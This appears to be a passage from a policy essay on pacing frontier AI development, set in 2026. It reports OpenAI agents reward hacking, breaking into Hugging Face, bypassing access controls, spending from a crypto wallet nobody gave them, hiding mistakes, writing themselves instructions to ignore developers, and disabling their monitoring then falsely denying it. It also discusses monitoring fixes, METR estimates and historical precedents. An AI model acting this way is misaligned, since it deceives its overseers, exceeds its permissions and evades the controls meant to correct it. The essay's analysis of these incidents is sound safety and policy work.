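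The attack couldn't have improved the agents' scores, because OpenAI was using a version of the scorer without the check they were trying to get past. The agents were cheating on a test, not pursuing a plan against humanity, and OpenAI found that an earlier training run had rewarded increasingly complex cheating. Researchers have seen this ordinary fault, known as reward hacking, in much weaker systems for at least a decade, but these agents could take it further than earlier systems could.

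Some of the agents refused to take part. One wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical", and another tried to stop the transfer of private data. Their refusals suggest that OpenAI's alignment training had some effect. But a group of agents can do damage even if most of its members behave well. If 99% of 1,200 agents refused to join an attack, 12 would still be willing.

OpenAI's slowness to notice may be more worrying than the attack. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't understand how much this mattered. After Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. Three days later, an alert at OpenAI led to an investigation, which found that its own agents were responsible.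 Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also highlights the missed signals.

### OpenAI's other cases

The Hugging Face incident was the most serious of its kind, but there were many others. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June, and it had often discovered them months later. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an agent that got past the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The agent repeatedly questioned whether this was ethical, but carried on. On 26 June, another agent found a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it and made a payment from it to complete a task. OpenAI discovered this in September.

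Other cases involved deception. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, mention models that hid mistakes or invented missing data. One unreleased model wrote itself instructions to ignore messages from its developers, and OpenAI found 27 summaries with such instructions.

OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing these cases, since no law required it to. But voluntary disclosure makes companies hard to compare, because the most open one will look the worst. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

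Security experts have pointed out that basic precautions could have prevented many of the incidents. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that the company had lacked some controls and that its models had improved faster than it expected. Chen also said the industry hadn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to responsibly scale at maximum speed". Chen's comments are evidence from inside a leading lab that safety work was not keeping up, although OpenAI was by then arguing for a slowdown.

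### METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic

Slow discovery of faults matters more if the models are improving faster. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. At that rate, if a fault stayed hidden for three months, the models would improve as much in that time as they used to in six.

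Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate comes mainly from an index of test scores, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, it got only 1.4. Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked slower than it was, or its models may be less finely tuned to the tests than its rivals'. METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from AI's help with the research.

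In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) is suspicious of the estimate. He notes that METR has close ties to the industry, that Anthropic removed the most useful evidence, and that the report came out shortly before the company sold shares to the public. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models. The missing evidence is a better reason for doubt than the timing, because without it readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points.

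METR published a second document the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but concluded that they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the estimate, thinks that doubling the pace must have taken a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that capabilities depend on both computing power and better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, the methods have to improve two to three times as fast. But researchers need computing power to test their methods too. If labour and computing power matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so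 the amount of labour has to rise by a factor of

2² to 3², or 4 to 9.

Cotra raises this to about 10 because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If the acceleration feeds on itself, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

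Narayanan distrusts extrapolations like this one. Responding to Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does, he argued that handing more tasks to AI needn't make the whole field progress faster. When AI began writing nearly all of some companies' code, they released software only moderately faster, and it wasn't clear that their users were better off. This objection has less force against METR's estimate, which is based on what the models can do, not on how busy the researchers are. But the estimate covers only well-specified tasks. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their trial, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had written.

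Test scores are also becoming less informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude from METR's tests of public models that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A regulator who wanted to link the pace of development to the state of safety would need to measure both well.

During its stay at Anthropic, METR planned to check how the company divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through. The result could have helped show whether safety work was keeping up at one of the companies that say they care most about safety.

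### AI that does safety research

If AI speeds up research on capabilities, it may also speed up research on safety. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026), reported that AI agents working as alignment researchers at Anthropic reduced ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), in small open models. The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

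This is probably the best evidence that safety work could keep up with AI development at full speed. A lab that can measure a fault can set thousands of agents to work on it without having to find thousands of experts. But the researchers had already chosen the faults and worked out how to measure them, and a small model may be easier to repair than a frontier one.

AI has been much worse at judging which safety research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of safety proposals and asked them to choose the better proposal in each. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Guessing would score 50% on average, and with only 92 pairs the standard error is about 5 points, so the best model's score was barely distinguishable from guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models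 scored near chance and one scored below it.

AI may therefore speed up the easier half of safety work. Suppose each yearly generation of models has 10 faults that a lab can measure and 10 that it can't, and the lab can just about fix all 20 in a year. If a new generation then comes every six months, and AI doubles the speed of repairing only the measurable faults, the lab faces 20 faults of each kind a year. It fixes all the measurable ones but only 10 of the others, so it falls behind by 10 faults a year. Its test results would still look excellent, because its tests couldn't detect any of the remaining faults.

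### Repairs after the incident

Huang expects engineers to learn from failures as AI advances, and OpenAI's engineers did so after the July incident. For most of the training and testing that could lead to a similar incident, OpenAI now requires systems that monitor the model's written reasoning. When these systems detect dangerous behaviour, they page researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI has also changed its training to reward models for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible.

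Nvidia released its safety platform on 28 September, about two months after OpenAI admitted responsibility. Hong reports Nvidia's claim that the platform could have stopped the July attack, but nobody can repeat the attack to test this. The agents escaped by finding unknown flaws in software OpenAI had already tested, and Nvidia's platform might also have had such flaws. Still, a second layer of protection outside the agents' reach is sensible, because they would have to defeat both layers.

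OpenAI's own findings make Nvidia's claim more plausible, though they don't support going at full speed. The company already monitored some of its training and most of its internal coding agents, but it hadn't switched monitoring on for these tests. It calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure when given the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT. OpenAI could therefore have greatly reduced the danger with methods it had already developed, but it had failed to use them everywhere, and people in a hurry are more likely to make that mistake.

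Supporters of speed can fairly say that this requires only better discipline, not a slowdown. But the repairs took time away from building new models. OpenAI paused some of its training and moved staff to safety work, and its largest planned training run was still on hold at the end of August. To this extent, one of the leading companies responded to its worst accident by doing what advocates of pacing recommend.

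The repairs didn't end the problem. In September an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access, and the company paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. Later that month, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation.

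OpenAI seems to be finding problems sooner. It took more than two months to discover the cryptocurrency payment made in June, but by mid-October it had already published a case from 6 October in which an AI grader tried to submit fraudulent reports. This comparison can be misleading, because a list published in October can include an October case only if somebody found it quickly. If other agents misbehaved that month and OpenAI doesn't notice until January, the list will have made it look faster at finding problems than it was.

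### Customers, courts and regulators

Huang and Zuckerberg say that companies have strong incentives to make AI safe. OpenAI's safeguards in July fit this view well but also show its limits, because the market seems to have encouraged safety in the product more than in internal testing. ChatGPT had good protections because customers use it and would notice if it misbehaved. The internal tests had weaker protections because, OpenAI explains, it wanted to learn what the models could do. That is a reasonable purpose, but customers couldn't see those tests or switch to a competitor because of them.

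Hugging Face and the owner of the hospital website had even less influence, since they hadn't bought the agents and couldn't have known about the tests.

Market incentives may have done more to correct the failures than to prevent them. An AI company that can't control its agents will find it harder to sell them to banks and hospitals, so OpenAI had good commercial reasons to fix the problems and publish the fixes. It may also have acted out of genuine concern or to avoid stricter laws. The public record doesn't show which motive mattered most.

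Liability could have done little here because the damage was so small. A court normally makes a company pay for the harm it caused, not for the harm it was lucky to avoid. Suppose that 99 out of 100 such incidents cause $1 million of damage and the other causes $100 billion. The average damage is about $1 billion, but the company would owe only a thousandth of that in 99 cases and might be unable to pay in the other.

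A regulator can also make a company correct a failure. On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure. Waymo, which says that nobody was hurt, then paused its driverless freeway rides across the country. The state could act without waiting for an injury or a lawsuit because Waymo needs its permission to operate. The cars could still run on city streets while the company looked for a solution. Nobody had comparable authority over OpenAI's internal tests, but the regulators that Amodei proposed in November would have it.

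### Why small accidents reveal little about disasters

The events of 2026 could seem reassuring because OpenAI's agents caused little damage, people discovered what had happened, and engineers made repairs. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who describes himself as a moderate, thinks the San Francisco AI scene exaggerates its fears. In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) writes that the step from incidents like this one to extinction "feels very religious". He is right that the incident doesn't show that extinction is likely, but it doesn't show that extinction is unlikely either.

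One is simply that rare events need a great deal of data. Waymo has driven more than 270 million miles, enough to show a large difference in injury crashes. But in the United States only a little over one person dies on the roads for every 100 million miles that people drive, so human drivers covering the same distance would have caused about three deaths. Even a perfect record would be barely enough to show that Waymo's cars kill fewer people. And Waymo has far more experience with driving than anyone has with frontier models. Suppose developers have built 20 of these without a catastrophe. If each had carried a 14% risk, the chance of getting through all 20 would be

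0.86²⁰ ≈ 5%.

So the record can rule out risks much higher than 14% per model, but not a risk of 5%, which would be intolerable.

This calculation also assumes that the models are all alike. Waymo can reasonably expect next month's journeys to resemble last month's, but AI developers build each new model to do things its predecessors couldn't. Amodei worries about agents that are as badly aligned as OpenAI's but more capable, and we can't learn how much damage such agents would do from any number of failures by weaker ones.

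Small accidents can also have different causes from large ones. In 2005 an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel found that BP had taken declining rates of everyday injuries as a sign that its American refineries were safe. Preventing falls and burns did little to prevent an explosion. Similarly, a lab could get good at stopping agents from cheating on tests without learning whether a more capable model would obey an order to shut down.

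Repairs can make the record misleading. If developers train a model not to show the behaviour that their monitors detect, they may remove the behaviour or teach the model to hide it. The number of recorded incidents falls either way. The second possibility is hard to dismiss because some agents have tampered with records of their own actions.

Small accidents are still worth studying because they can reveal how a failure happens, even when they can't show how often a disaster would. Before July, people could reasonably doubt that hundreds of agents would cooperate in an attack nobody had ordered. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent investigators look for the causes of the most serious ones. Companies could also record how long each fault went unnoticed. If that time shrank faster than the time between new generations of models, it would be decent evidence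 that safety work was catching up. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI's agents misbehaved in ways the company took months to discover, while it was training their successors.

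## Case histories: technologies that were slowed, and AI pauses already tried

Frontier AI has a short record, so both sides also argue from older technologies. Huang points to cars. People who want a slowdown often mention the biologists who paused some of their own research in 1974, and people who oppose one can point to Golden Rice, a crop that might have saved many children if it had arrived sooner. In these cases, delay did the least harm when it had a clear purpose and end. The AI companies' own pauses in 2026 were short, and Anthropic's delay of a training run has probably put off dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

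### Cars and the laws of 1966

Cars did become much safer as they advanced. US government figures give these numbers of deaths for every 100 million miles that Americans drove:

| 1921 | 1930 | 1940 | 1950 | 1960 | 1966 | 1980 | 2000 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24.1 | 15.1 | 10.9 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

The rate had fallen by 77% by 1966, before the federal government began setting general safety standards for new cars. Engineers had improved brakes, tyres and windscreens, and cities had put up traffic lights. This period fits Huang's view best, though states had also made drivers get licences and obey speed limits.

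But the rate rose between 1960 and 1966. In 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused carmakers of neglecting safety in their designs, and in September 1966 President Lyndon Johnson signed two laws. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act let the government set standards for new vehicles and made manufacturers tell owners about defects. The Highway Safety Act pushed states to run safety programmes in areas such as driver training, road design and drunk driving.

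The death rate fell by about 3.2% a year from 1921 to 1966 and by about 3.7% a year from then until 2000, which could suggest that the laws made little difference. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that the vehicle standards had saved nobody overall, because people in safer cars drove less carefully. But the earlier decline might have slowed without the laws, since a city that has already installed its traffic lights has to find other ways to save lives.

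Charles Kahane, of the federal road safety agency, estimated in 2015 that safety technology in vehicles had saved about 27,600 lives in 2012. About 33,800 people died on the roads that year, or 1.14 for every 100 million miles. Without the technology, the rate would have been about

1.14 × (33,800 + 27,600) / 33,800 ≈ 2.1.

The rate was 5.1 in 1960. If Kahane is right, changes outside the vehicle, such as better roads, better emergency medicine and less drunk driving, lowered it to about 2.1, and technology inside the vehicle lowered it further to 1.14.

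Much of that technology needed a law before it saved many people. Seat belts account for more than half of the lives Kahane counted as saved since 1960. Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, designed the modern three-point belt in 1959. Federal rules required shoulder belts in the front of new cars from 1968, but in the early 1980s only about one American in seven wore a belt. In 1984 New York became the first state to require people to wear them. Other states followed, and about nine in ten Americans now wear one.

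So Huang is right that cars became safer as they advanced, but his example supports neither leaving safety to market forces nor slowing development. The 1966 laws regulated cars without limiting how quickly companies could improve them, and American carmakers still certify their own vehicles instead of waiting for the government to approve each model.

The car industry of 1966 resembled frontier AI in some ways. A few very rich companies dominated it, and one of them, General Motors, had private detectives investigate Nader. But a carmaker could recall a faulty model, and engineers and regulators had decades to learn from crashes. Even with those advantages, well over three million Americans have died on the roads.

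### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to combine DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a kind of bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg put off the experiment.

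In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and inserting DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. The following February, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the moratorium with safety rules that became stricter as the possible danger increased. For some experiments they wanted bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, which took biologists longer to breed than they had hoped. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued formal rules in June 1976.

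The moratorium lasted only seven months and covered a small part of biology. The rules probably hindered research more. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to produce insulin in bacteria took its work to a high-security laboratory in England, because American rules made it hard to use human genes, and contamination ruined the experiment. The new company Genentech avoided those restrictions by assembling the gene chemically, and succeeded the same year. American regulators approved its insulin in 1982. The rules slowed some researchers but didn't stop the technology, and most diabetics could meanwhile use insulin from pigs and cattle.

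Scientists also tested the original worry during the delay. A team led by Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin at the NIH put DNA from a mouse cancer virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. They reported in 1979 that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH had begun to relax its rules by then, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments. Nobody has traced an epidemic to recombinant DNA research. James Watson came to regret signing the 1974 letter.

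A harmless result doesn't prove that Watson should have refused to sign. Suppose scientists pause work on 20 alarming technologies, each pause costs $1 billion, and one of the technologies would otherwise have done $100 billion of damage. Together the pauses cost $20 billion and prevent $100 billion of damage, even though 19 of them look foolish in hindsight.

The biologists did worry about a danger that would be hard to undo. An organism that spreads can't be recalled, and neither can a model whose weights people have copied. In this respect, their work resembled frontier AI more than cars did.

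But the biologists had a much easier time stopping. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and most depended on public grants that a government could withdraw. Genentech didn't exist until 1976, so hardly anyone stood to lose a fortune by stopping, whereas Anthropic's IPO alone raised more than $81 billion. The biologists could also settle much of their disagreement by testing bacteria on mice, but AI researchers have no comparable test for a superintelligence that nobody has built.

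The moratorium is also weaker evidence than it seems that rival countries can pause together. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar while their government was secretly setting up a weapons programme that would use genetic engineering. The participants deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda. A pause among researchers who publish their work can hold without affecting a secret programme, and the Asilomar agreement gave nobody the power to look for one.

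### Golden Rice

Golden Rice contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The World Health Organization has long estimated that 250,000 to 500,000 children go blind each year because they lack the vitamin, and that about half of them die within a year. Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer, who led the project, announced the rice in January 2000, but nearly 25 years later hardly anyone was eating it.

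The estimated harm from that delay is large but very uncertain. In a 2006 study, Alexander Stein and colleagues calculated that the rice could save between about 5,500 and 40,000 lives a year in India, depending on assumptions such as how many people would eat it. In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life to the delay over roughly a decade, and they blamed opponents of the crop. Greenpeace had campaigned against it for years, and in 2013 protesters in the Philippines tore up a field trial.

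The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover disagreed in 2016, arguing that the rice wasn't ready and that activists hadn't caused the delay. The original version contained so little beta-carotene that critics doubted it would help, and a version with up to 23 times as much arrived only in 2005. Researchers then spent years breeding a strain that yielded less than the varieties farmers already grew, before having to switch to another.

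In a 2019 book, the journalist Ed Regis blamed regulation more than the protests. Every field trial needed a permit, and the high cost of getting a genetically modified plant approved encouraged researchers to settle on one strain before they knew how well it would grow. If he is right, the rules partly caused some of the technical failures, which makes it hard to say how many of the lost years to blame on the opponents.

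The Philippines approved the rice for farming in 2021, but in April 2024 a court there revoked the permit, citing uncertainty about its safety. The harm from delay also depends on whether children can get vitamin A in other ways. Stone and Glover noted that vitamin A deficiency among Philippine children had fallen sharply in the 2000s without Golden Rice, thanks partly to capsules and fortified food. A child already protected by capsules gains little from the rice. Estimates of how many lives would be lost by slowing AI should likewise account for other ways of saving those lives.

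Golden Rice's backers were also much less able to overcome opposition than AI developers are. A few public institutions developed the rice, and its inventors arranged for poor farmers to use it without paying royalties, so few people stood to make much money from it. Frontier AI developers can pay for lobbyists and lawyers. The possible harm from the rice was also far easier to limit, because farmers could have gone back to ordinary seed.

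Still, Golden Rice gives supporters of speed a precedent. Poor children would have gained most from it but had no say, and nobody had to justify each extra year of waiting. The biologists of 1974 had promised a conference within about a year, but opponents of Golden Rice never had to agree on what evidence would satisfy them. The Statement on Superintelligence has a similar weakness.

### OpenAI's two pauses

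The first AI precedent is the pause that the 2023 letter called for, which didn't happen. After the letter, Altman said that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. He was describing the company's existing plans, but an outsider could have mistaken them for compliance. Outsiders can't tell a pause from an ordinary gap between training runs unless they know what the company would otherwise have done.

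OpenAI interrupted its plans in August 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two main reasons: the Hugging Face incident, and early signs that an unreleased model called Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release for two weeks to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer.

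OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research". The pause is over, but the new monitoring will keep using about a fifth as much computing power as the model activity it covers. Stricter security also delayed some safety research, because that research also requires running dangerous models. OpenAI moved that work to the secure systems first, and other labs would be wise to do the same.

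Anthropic didn't join in. It had said a few days earlier that its most capable models didn't need a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). So a leading lab was willing to pause for two weeks while its closest rival carried on, which counts slightly against the claim that no company can slow down alone. But two weeks is short compared with a lead of several months.

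The September pause was broader. During a training task on 20 September, an OpenAI agent was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, without access to the live internet. It found a gap in a filter that controlled which web addresses it could look up, and reached a public chatbot. When OpenAI argued that the training was safe, it had assumed this couldn't happen. The company stopped the run and then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

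Before resuming, the company had to confirm that it had closed the gap and then have testers attack the system again. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, describes the company's current controls. Frontier training has no live internet access, OpenAI continually uses the strongest models to look for ways out, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

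This is close to the pause Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023, in which a failed safety test triggers a halt and a repair ends it, except that other developers didn't stop too. OpenAI's pause worked quickly because engineers could identify the hole and check that they had closed it. If OpenAI had been waiting for evidence that its models would never try to escape, nobody could have said in advance what would be enough, and the pause might have lasted years or ended early under commercial pressure.

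### Anthropic's delay

In November, Anthropic decided that its alignment and security weren't yet good enough for the next generation of models, so it postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei writes that no safety or security incident prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

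Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay doesn't affect models customers already use. Anthropic has tied the end of the delay to a date rather than a published test the model must pass, so outsiders can see whether it waits until January but not whether its safeguards are good enough by then.

One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and been about to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would probably produce a whistleblower. Evaluators inside the company could look for evidence by comparing its training plans from before and after the decision, if they were allowed to.

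Anthropic has also begun to wait 14 days before using each new model to improve future ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days.

### Why six weeks becomes two or three days

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, has modelled both measures. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's median estimate that the six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

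This is because researchers can still test new methods, improve existing models and use those models to write code during the delay. A model that starts pretraining in January can include whatever they discovered in the meantime, so it should be better than the one they would have started in November. Larsen and colleagues even think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers.

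What Anthropic loses is mainly the extra help that the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks. In a much simpler model than the project's, suppose research goes at speed 1 with the existing models and 1 + *x* with the new one. Having the new model 42 days late costs 42*x* days' worth of research at the old speed, and making up for this at the new speed takes

42*x* / (1 + *x*) days.

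The delay is about 2.4 days if the new model would speed up research by 6%, and 14 days if it would speed up research by 50%. It would be the full 42 days only if all research had stopped.

A waiting period has more effect because it applies to every new model, including later ones that would speed up research much more. This table compares the estimates, in which "white-collar work" means nearly all of it:

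| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| Waiting 14 days with each model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of white-collar work | Lifland |
| Waiting 60–90 days with each model | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, 3.5–5 months to automation of white-collar work | Lifland |
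| Limiting capabilities research to 15% of computing power | About a year to an intelligence explosion | Dean and Larsen |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Each delay is more than twice as long as the wait that causes it, because a model that starts helping late also makes its successor late. But even the longer delay is far short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes pacing could provide.

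These figures come from the same group's work, so they don't independently confirm one another. Lifland stresses that they are medians of wide ranges. He also generously assumes that the 60-to-90-day wait would start in January 2027 and cover even small improvements. But whatever the exact numbers, delaying one stage of the work achieves little if everyone can carry on with the rest, which is why Dean and Larsen would limit the computing power used for capabilities research.

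The estimate also affects how much credit Anthropic deserves. If the delay sets back the company's technical progress by only two or three days, its technical lead shrinks by only about that much. Anthropic may lose more as a business, because customers could switch to a rival while they wait for its next product. But to count the delay as a six-week sacrifice in the race, Amodei would have to explain why the research that continues doesn't make up for most of it.

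Lifland's figure doesn't measure what Anthropic says the delay is for, though. If the company uses the six weeks to make its next model much harder to steal, it will have reduced a serious danger even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as early as they would have without the delay. It could also have moved staff to safety work without a delay, so the benefit of the delay itself is whatever work they finish before January that would otherwise have come too late.

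Lifland calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction, but he wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China.

### How people choose their precedents

Three old technologies and a few months of AI pauses can't show how often slowing down is wise. People also tend to remember the cases that suit them. Golden Rice became famous because the delay seemed so harmful. When a delay prevents a disaster, people may never find out, unless the disaster happens somewhere else. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US drug regulator, repeatedly refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence of its safety. Americans know what they avoided because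 the drug left more than 10,000 babies around the world with severe birth defects.

The AI cases also have a selection problem. They include only pauses that companies chose to announce, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had reasons to look responsible. The public may never find out about a lab that considered stopping and decided against it. The announced pauses show that companies can stop for a few days or weeks, but not how often they stop when they should.

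Leaded petrol is a less familiar precedent that is uncomfortable for both sides. In 1924 several workers died after breathing the lead compound that American companies were adding to petrol to make engines run better. The manufacturer suspended sales in 1925, and the government asked a committee of experts to investigate. Given only about seven months, the committee examined 252 men, many of them drivers and garage workers, and found no good grounds for a ban. It warned, though, that longer use might reveal slower kinds of harm, and asked for more research. Sales resumed in 1926. The industry paid for most of the research over the next few decades, and the United States didn't completely ban leaded petrol for road vehicles until 1996.
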